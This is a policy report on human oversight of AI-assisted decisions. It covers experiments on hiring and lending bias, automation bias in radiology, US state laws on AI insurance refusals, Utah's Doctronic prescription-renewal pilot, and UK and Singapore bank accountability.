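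The choices involved real money, though not much. A recruiter paid a wage of 100 points and earned four points for each sum the chosen applicant had got right. A banker earned whatever the chosen borrower repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, recruiters made about €6 on average and bankers €4.40.

The researchers measured discrimination by estimating how much being a woman competing with a man, or an Italian competing with a German, changed an applicant's chances of being chosen. They controlled for age, education, income and interview score. They had also asked the professionals beforehand which applicants they preferred, and found that AI did not strengthen the effect of those preferences.

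### Results for gender and nationality

Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, although 51% of them had said they preferred men. With the fair AI, this advantage for women disappeared, so the study's main finding, that fair AI reduced gender bias, means that it helped men.

The discriminatory AI also shifted choices towards men, but it is unclear how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The longer report's detailed results show a smaller advantage for women overall, and a bias against women when the professional was a man. In both accounts, the professionals did not block the system's preference for men.

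The estimates for people without AI imply that German professionals chose an Italian candidate over a similar German one about 44% of the time. Italian professionals were almost evenly split, although they had said they preferred Italian applicants. German professionals were more likely than Italians to report that their company had a diversity policy, so having one evidently did not guarantee impartial choices.

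The fair AI left the Germans' bias against Italians in place, which is not very surprising, because a system that ignores nationality gives a biased person no particular reason to reconsider. The discriminatory AI reduced Italian applicants' chances. Italian professionals seem to have shifted the most, from near neutrality to a bias against fellow Italians, but according to another passage of the report, the system influenced Germans more. The comparison between countries is therefore less certain than the overall result.

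Most professionals paid little attention to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one and rated the two as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. People who said they had relied on the AI didn't follow its grades more often than others did, which is a good reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of how they use a score.

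Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money. Recruiters who saw the discriminatory AI's grades chose applicants who averaged 60 correct sums. If they had followed its advice, their choices would have averaged 65. Following the fair AI would have produced an average of 61. These figures may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between. But they also point to a conflict between fairness and profit for employers, since the discriminatory system was more profitable to follow.

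### What the interviews added

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them joined group workshops. All seven were Italian, so the workshops can't explain the differences between countries.

Interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging an individual's situation and "soft" qualities. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They tended to defer to their employers, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of fitting intentions, which a clearer explanation of the system wouldn't fix.

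After further workshops with 14 specialists and eight Commission policymakers, the researchers recommended that employers document overrides, require reasons for them and check them for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Sterz and colleagues warned that requiring reasons for overrides could backfire. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

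### How far the results carry over to real decisions

The three groups did the same task and differed only in the AI advice, so the experiment is good evidence that advice can push professionals towards discrimination even when they know what the system does. It can't show how often this happens in real banks and personnel departments.

One reason is that little was at stake. A recruiter who ignored the discriminatory AI lost about 84 cents on average. Nobody asked the professionals to justify their choices, and no rejected applicant could complain. Accountability might make a recruiter more careful, but it might also make her follow the AI, because a decision that matches its advice is easier to defend.

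The professionals also saw only the information the AI had used. In practice, a recruiter may learn from a CV or a conversation what the software missed. Workshop participants said that some of the applicant details did not suit their work and that interviews were central to real hiring.

The experiment tested how professionals use AI advice more than it tested oversight in the strict sense. They made each choice themselves, so there was no automatic decision for them to stop. People might behave differently if a rejection would go out unless they overturned it.

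The conclusion that human oversight "does not prevent discrimination" should also be weighed against what the AI would have done alone. The professionals' choices were worse for Italian applicants when they had the discriminatory AI's advice than when they chose without it. But they disregarded most of that advice, so the AI would probably have discriminated even more on its own. They reduced both the system's bias and its accuracy, apparently without distinguishing between the two.

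### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

The JRC researchers concluded that the professionals in their experiment were averse to algorithms and did not show automation bias. Clinicians reading scans often make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a strict test of automation bias, which counts the cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then drops it for a wrong one from the AI. An agreement rate, such as the one between physicians and prescribing software in Utah, is a much weaker measure.

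A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If these effects held elsewhere, AI advice would help on balance, despite automation bias, whenever the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases, or 42% for students.

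But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors matters most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers planted far more errors than a hospital would accept, so the percentages don't carry over directly to practice.

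Reviewers may also recognise the right answer and still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management plan to follow the AI. A hospital that checked only their classifications would have missed these changes.

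In breast screening, two readers normally assess each scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with the human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

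### Evidence from teams, courts and child welfare

These mixed results fit *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of human-AI teams that Wilson and colleagues cited. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams gained where people were already better than the AI. According to MIT Sloan, they also did better at creating content, which is not what a loan officer or benefits reviewer does. AI has improved greatly since then, so if the pattern still holds, adding a person now improves accuracy in fewer decisions.

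How a person and a system work together also matters. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining their independent judgments reliably beats either party alone. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first has no independent judgment to contribute. The paper also argues that researchers have neglected how people learn from feedback, which the JRC's interviewees said they lacked.

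Evidence from real decisions is much scarcer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, discusses the first randomised field trial of a decision aid in the legal field. The trial had a sample of 1,891 and found no significant effect on its main outcomes. The review presents this as some reassurance against automation bias, but the reassurance is fairly weak. The result would be the same if judges ignored the scores or followed a mixture of good and bad ones, so it doesn't show whether they overrode the right scores.

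A more direct test came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault caused a child-welfare tool to show staff wrong risk scores for some of the families they were screening. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the JRC's professionals, these staff had information the system had not used, including what the caller had told them.

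### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

If a system decides 100 cases and gets 5 wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors removes 2. But if she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 95 correct decisions, she adds 2.85. The total rises from 5 errors to 5.85, so the review makes the decisions slightly worse.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). In this example, she would have to catch more than 57% of the errors, or still catch 40% but wrongly overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs.

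The same reviewer can be useful with a worse system:

| System's errors in 100 cases | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.85 | 5.85 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

A reviewer does as much good as harm when the system errs in about 7% of cases. As a system improves, she has to become more reluctant to overrule it, or she will do more harm than good.

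Counting errors gives them all equal weight. If the reviewer mostly corrects wrongful refusals of housing benefit and mostly adds mistaken approvals, the city might accept 5.85 errors instead of 5. With these figures, review is worthwhile if each error she removes is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as each one she adds.

The sum also helps to decide how many planted errors an overseer should catch, which Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify. A reviewer who caught seven in ten would reduce the errors in this example only modestly, from 5 to 4.35. That result depends on the 3% of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. To measure that figure, a test must include correct outputs as well as planted errors.

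### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of public algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem goes beyond weak reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on oversight that research suggests people can't reliably provide. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

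Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

The evidence for the first part of Green's argument is strong, though the child-welfare and screening results show that people sometimes catch errors. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised human review. His account fits quite well with the British employers who called their tools decision support while their managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates. But some agencies would buy the same software without an oversight rule, and repealing the rule in those cases would only remove a person who might have helped.

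Researchers who are more hopeful about oversight reply that most failures come from poor arrangements that employers can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't damage their careers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for a human overseer, any of which would give an office something specific to test: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either could alone.

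Changing which cases people review can matter as much as training the reviewers. Suppose the system in the example can flag its 20 least certain cases, and these contain four of its five errors. The same reviewer, checking only those 20, would remove 1.6 errors and add 0.48. The total would fall from 5 to 3.88, and the reviewer would do a fifth of the work. This depends on how well the system's certainty estimates predict its errors, which an office would have to check.

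A breast screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues, cited in the screening study, tested a different division of labour, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI read each scan separately, so the hospital could use their disagreements to identify scans that needed another look. Independent human readings halved and cancer detection held steady, but cases that needed a further decision because the two readings disagreed rose by 38%.

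Small tests are also feasible. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans included a false finding by the AI. A benefits office could run a similar test on old applications whose correct outcome it knows, although it would need many more cases to measure a wrongful override rate of 2% or 3%.

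Green and those who favour better design agree on much of this, since his proposal also depends on evidence that oversight works. Gaudeul and colleagues agree with him that institutions must supervise the human overseers, but add that an institution with biased norms may fail at this too. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens before the evidence exists. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors in a trial, a supporter of better design might retrain them and test again while the system stayed in use. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not have started using the system.

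## Insurance refusals and prescriptions in American medicine

A growing number of American states let insurers' software approve payment for care by itself, but require a health professional to make any decision to refuse payment on medical grounds. Utah has passed such a law and is also running a trial in which AI may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, so the two rules can be compared within one state.

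### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States. Both had been covered by Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

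The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary, and that it pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions. Even if a doctor signed every refusal, the alleged target would have left little freedom to disagree with the software.

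The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed got more than 90% of refusals reversed. News reports often repeat this as a 90% error rate, but the figure covers only refusals that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, patients challenged about two of every 1,000 refusals, and we can't be certain from those appeals how many of the other 998 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because it has received new information.

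High reversal rates are also common where nobody has shown that AI was involved. In prior authorization, an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned about 82% of the prior authorization refusals that people appealed in 2023.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because Medicare law overrides them, but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide how accurate nH Predict was, or whether UnitedHealth had let it replace doctors.

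### What a reviewer must do before refusing care

Under federal rules, a Medicare Advantage plan can't refuse care as medically unnecessary until a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise has reviewed the case. According to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, allows plans to use AI to help with prior authorization if it takes account of the patient's condition and the treating doctor's recommendations. CMS also said in 2024 that plans can't end someone's post-hospital care solely because of a predicted length of stay, which is close to what the families accuse UnitedHealth of doing.

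Washington has one of the more detailed state laws, and most of it took effect on 11 June 2026. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional acting within their scope of practice, may refuse a request for treatment as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. AI may not be "the sole means used to deny, delay, or modify" care, but algorithms may approve requests without human review.

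The law is stricter than one that requires only a signature, because the reviewer must consider particular evidence. An insurer would break the law if its doctors saw only a score and a recommended answer. Insurers must also make sure that the AI doesn't rely solely on data about groups of patients, review the AI's performance periodically, and let the state's insurance commissioner audit their policies for using AI.

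The law is less clear about software that influences a doctor's decision. If software recommends refusing an operation and a doctor agrees after reading the file, AI was not the sole means of refusal, however much the recommendation affected her. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* describes how software can shape decisions that clinicians formally make, for example by picking out requests for extra scrutiny or marking documents as incomplete. Letting software approve the easy requests may strengthen this effect, because reviewers then see only the files it didn't approve.

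Washington's law limits how long insurers can take to decide a request but sets no minimum time for review. An insurer has three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide an ordinary electronic request that contains the necessary information, and one day for an urgent one. These limits protect patients from delay but pressure insurers that have too few doctors. Colorado's employment rules, by contrast, treat the time a reviewer had as evidence.

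When an insurer refuses a request, it must tell the patient and the doctor the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the professional who had clinical oversight of the decision. A surgeon could then see, for example, that a dermatologist had overseen the refusal of a back operation. That paragraph of the law doesn't require the refusal notice to mention AI, but according to Silverboard and colleagues, insurers must report to the commissioner how many requests they refused with the help of AI.

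Utah's Senate Bill 319, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses AI's influence on refusals more directly. According to Silverboard and colleagues, professionals must base refusals on their independent medical judgment, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations". Insurers must also disclose to the state, providers and patients whether they use AI to review requests, which is easier to check than whether a professional's judgment was independent. The National Law Review reports that insurers must also explain this use on their websites in easily understandable language.

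At least nine states now restrict the use of AI alone to refuse care. California passed its law in 2024, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, and Alabama, Georgia, Utah and Washington did so in the first five months of 2026. Indiana's 2026 law instead bars insurers from relying on AI alone to "downcode" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. States also check compliance differently. Alabama requires an annual certificate from each insurer, while Maryland requires quarterly figures on refusals and lets its commissioner investigate a sharp rise.

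These laws leave out many patients. State insurance laws generally can't bind employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, and Medicare Advantage plans are regulated mainly by the federal government. Washington State's legislature also left out the private organisations that manage care for people on Medicaid, the public programme for those with low incomes. It acknowledged in the bill that these patients deserve the same protection and said it intended to include them as soon as feasible.

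### How Doctronic renews a prescription

In January 2026, Utah announced its pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and online appointments with doctors. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The state said in its announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), that it hoped to reduce missed doses, improve access and lower costs.

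The full terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025. It ran for 12 months from signature and could be extended once, by up to a year.

A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills can request a renewal through Doctronic. She proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle, and Doctronic checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The AI asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms, new illnesses or allergies, and it checks her other medicines for interactions. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can send a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You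 Now* gives the price as $4.

The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which includes contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left all injectable drugs off the list.

The AI must pass a renewal to a doctor licensed in Utah if the database shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict or the case is too complex. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The AI therefore has no general power to refuse a renewal on medical grounds by itself. But if the software can't match the patient to the prescription, for example because a photograph is blurred, the patient gets an email address for technical support and may be left without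 a renewal.

### How doctors' review is withdrawn

Sources disagree about how long doctors must check every renewal. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and Dinsmore describe a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients overall. Because the drug list has at least nine classes, a per-class rule would have required at least 2,250 checks before the AI could act alone across the list.

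The agreement sets out three stages, and Utah has since used a similar structure for a company called Nolla Health:

| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions | What a doctor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | Stop the prescription |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Contact the patient or pharmacy, and correct the system |
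| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample | Find patterns of error, and help the patients in the sample |

In the first stage, the doctor is a human in the loop. Once doctors review prescriptions only after they are issued, the patient may have collected the pills before the review. When doctors review only a sample, they have at most a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular bad renewal, unless the AI, the patient or the pharmacist has already raised a concern.

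Small numbers of patients are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such case among the first 250 patients would be only 22%. The chance rises to about 71% across all 1,250 patients in the first two stages. Doctors would also have to recognise the mistake.

Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the first stage can end, even after it reaches 250 patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The office can also amend the plan in writing, which may be why Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of only 10% of cases, while the original agreement calls for checking all of them. The pilot was still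 in its first stage after seven months. About a month earlier, the company had expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### What five months of reviews found

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%.

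Out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 66 renewals and questioned six or seven. They thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine. For a new system, too much caution is better than too little, and the state welcomed it. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after these results, the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs. Each such change could also let through renewals that physicians would have questioned, so the earlier agreement rate might not apply to the adjusted system.

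The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their responsibility for patients gave them reason to care about safety, but their company's product depended on the results. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A more favourable figure of 97% also needs care. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of the recommended renewals at least one physician found renewal appropriate. No second review is reported for cases where the first physician agreed with the AI, so the procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

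The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, a physician might have approved the same unsafe renewal. A better test would also have some patients speak to a doctor who hadn't seen the AI's recommendation, then compare what the doctor and the AI learned.

Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is useful because no system can match every physician if physicians differ, but agreement doesn't establish that the shared answer is right.

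The evidence on harm is limited but mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents. An analysis rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to affect ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

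### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026 the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each renewal is an occasion to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks might stay on unsuitable treatment "for months or years".

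The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That addresses the concern about patients in April but not about what happens when the reviews stop. Officials also pointed out that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to help assess the results and future proposals.

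ABC News reported in July that the pilot's official overseers were five AI specialists, none of them doctors. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah Medical Board, said its members had in effect been told that they had no say. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that one member complained at the June meeting that the discussion had begun with how to use AI this way rather than whether to.

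National organisations made similar objections. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, disputed that renewals are a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, opposed any move to automatic renewals without independent evidence of safety and appropriate physician oversight. It wanted researchers to find out whether the AI misses important problems, as well as how often it agrees with doctors.

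Utah replies to such concerns that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics imply. In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that busy clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with limited individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already give some patients an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber. On this view, it would be unfair to compare the AI with an ideal consultation.

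But the office also admitted that those comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, whereas Doctronic has her answers and a record of dispensed drugs. Laboratory results and earlier notes matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office still decided not to require access to a full medical record, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude them. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free online appointment, and document why they decline.

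The office's reasoning is weak where it argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin and several statins, and the same memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a full record.

The office's proposals for riskier drugs fit the evidence better. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. State slides later reported that one drug had been removed and that the process for certain others was clearer. The original three stages required the same review for a blood thinner as for a vitamin supplement,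 whereas this approach bases the amount of human review on the harm a mistake with a particular drug could cause.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, Utah's professional licensing division won't act against Doctronic for authorising renewals if the company keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. In the later stages, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who hadn't reviewed it, which might lead a patient to believe that a doctor had checked it.

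The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced those terms, a patient who paid $4 for a renewal and then suffered a serious bleed could have recovered no more than $200.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thought the pilot deserved serious consideration because many patients struggle to see a doctor, but questioned who would be accountable for errors. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and that the damages limit not apply to the pilot. In later slides, the state listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements.

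Mello also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may discover unrelated problems when they come. AI renewals might reduce these visits even if every renewal were correct, and checks of individual renewals would not detect the loss. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

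On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla's AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two more pilots, by Legion and August AI.

A first prescription requires more judgment than a renewal because no doctor has yet diagnosed the condition or chosen a drug. In April, state officials reassured the licensing board that Doctronic's AI was prohibited from starting new treatments. That prohibition remained, but within six months the state had let another company's AI start them. In March, Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a system expands after approval without the scrutiny it first received.

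Nolla's narrow list reduces the risk, because a wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than the wrong dose of a blood thinner. This may justify reviewing fewer patients in advance. It is harder to say whether results from acne treatment would support a pilot with more dangerous drugs. Officials told the licensing board that they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### Why software may approve but not refuse

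Under both the insurance laws and the Utah pilots, software may approve a request alone, or will be able to after a trial, but a request it doesn't approve on medical grounds goes to a professional. The two kinds of approval differ in how much human judgment remains. When an insurer's software approves a back operation, a surgeon has already examined the patient and recommended it, so automatic approval removes a second opinion. When Doctronic's AI renews a prescription in the later stages of its pilot, the last medical judgment may be months old, and the pharmacist's may be the only current one.

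Distrust of insurers is a good explanation for the insurance laws. An insurer usually saves money when it refuses care, so legislators have reason to worry about a tool that makes refusals cheaper. Both parties share the concern. Washington's bill passed the state's two chambers 49 to 0 and 94 to 0, and Alabama, a much more conservative state, passed a related law. Indiana's law also stops doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-generated claims that no person has reviewed, which suggests that legislators worry about financial motives more generally.

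That explanation doesn't work for Doctronic, which charges for renewals and so has a financial reason to approve them. If financial motives decided where states required a human, Utah would require one for approvals. Officials may regard a mistaken renewal as less harmful than a missed one. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets can suffer a stroke, and someone without a doctor may have no other way to renew a prescription.

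The shortage of doctors strengthens this argument. It can explain why officials wanted to automate some medical work, but not why they chose renewals over refusals. In its application, Doctronic stated that all but five of Utah's counties lacked enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Doctors also often go unpaid for the time they spend on renewals. But other states have shortages too and haven't responded by letting AI prescribe, and the states require doctors to review insurance refusals even though that also takes their time.

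Cost also only partly explains why software may approve insurance requests but not refuse them. Automated approvals save reviewers' time, but automating refusals as well would save more, so legislators evidently accepted some cost to protect patients.

In Utah, supporters cite estimates that patients' failure to take prescribed medicines causes at least $100 billion in costs and 125,000 deaths nationwide each year. These figures cover every reason for missing medication, including forgetting it or being unable to afford it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who can't pay. Making prescriptions easier to get could still help, but the benefit would be much smaller than the full estimates.

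Malpractice liability might explain the difference if patients could sue more easily over a bad prescription than over a wrongful refusal, because prescriptions would then have less need for a human check. This is partly plausible, since federal law often limits patients with employer insurance to recovering the benefit the insurer refused. But the explanation fits the pilot poorly, because Doctronic's original terms tried to exclude malpractice claims and the state had to waive professional discipline before the pilot could begin. The law is also unsettled. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that an established doctrine on drug makers' duty to warn operates differently when AI advises patients directly instead of assisting a doctor.

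The influence of the medical profession probably explains more. Washington's medical association helped develop the state's bill with hospitals and a surgeons' group (WSMA, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to refuse care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The law protects patients, but it also protects doctors' recommendations from insurers. Doctors' organisations also wanted to keep professional control in Utah, and their reasons may be sound even if they serve the profession's interests.

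They had less success there because the sandbox office could waive the rules without their agreement. Utah's legislature had given the office that power in 2024 for companies in any industry, before anyone proposed using it to let AI renew prescriptions. The Food and Drug Administration has also signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

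## Banks in the United Kingdom and Singapore

Financial supervisors in the United Kingdom and Singapore seldom ask for a person to be involved in every decision, whereas Washington State requires a health professional to decide every refusal an insurer makes on medical grounds. The supervisors put more weight on making named people, usually senior executives, accountable for a bank's whole decision-making process.

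Volume is one reason not to require human approval of every decision. Large banks handle millions of payments a day, and trading software can place an order faster than anyone can read it. If the law required a signature on each one, banks would either stop offering the service or approve transactions without checking them. Supervisors also worry about harm that single cases don't reveal. A credit model that slightly overrates every applicant may produce decisions that look reasonable individually but still cause heavy losses in a recession. The executive who sets lending policy should notice this even if no loan officer does.

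The 2008 financial crisis gave British legislators another reason to hold senior bankers individually accountable. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that they had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Adding a clerk to approve an AI system's outputs doesn't solve that problem when a committee, a risk team and a supplier share responsibility for the system.

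### What a senior manager must show

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A bank needs regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a post such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It must also give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.

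The regime has no separate role for AI. For a credit-scoring system, the heads of lending, technology and risk would probably each answer for a different part. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks that use their own models to calculate their capital needs to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

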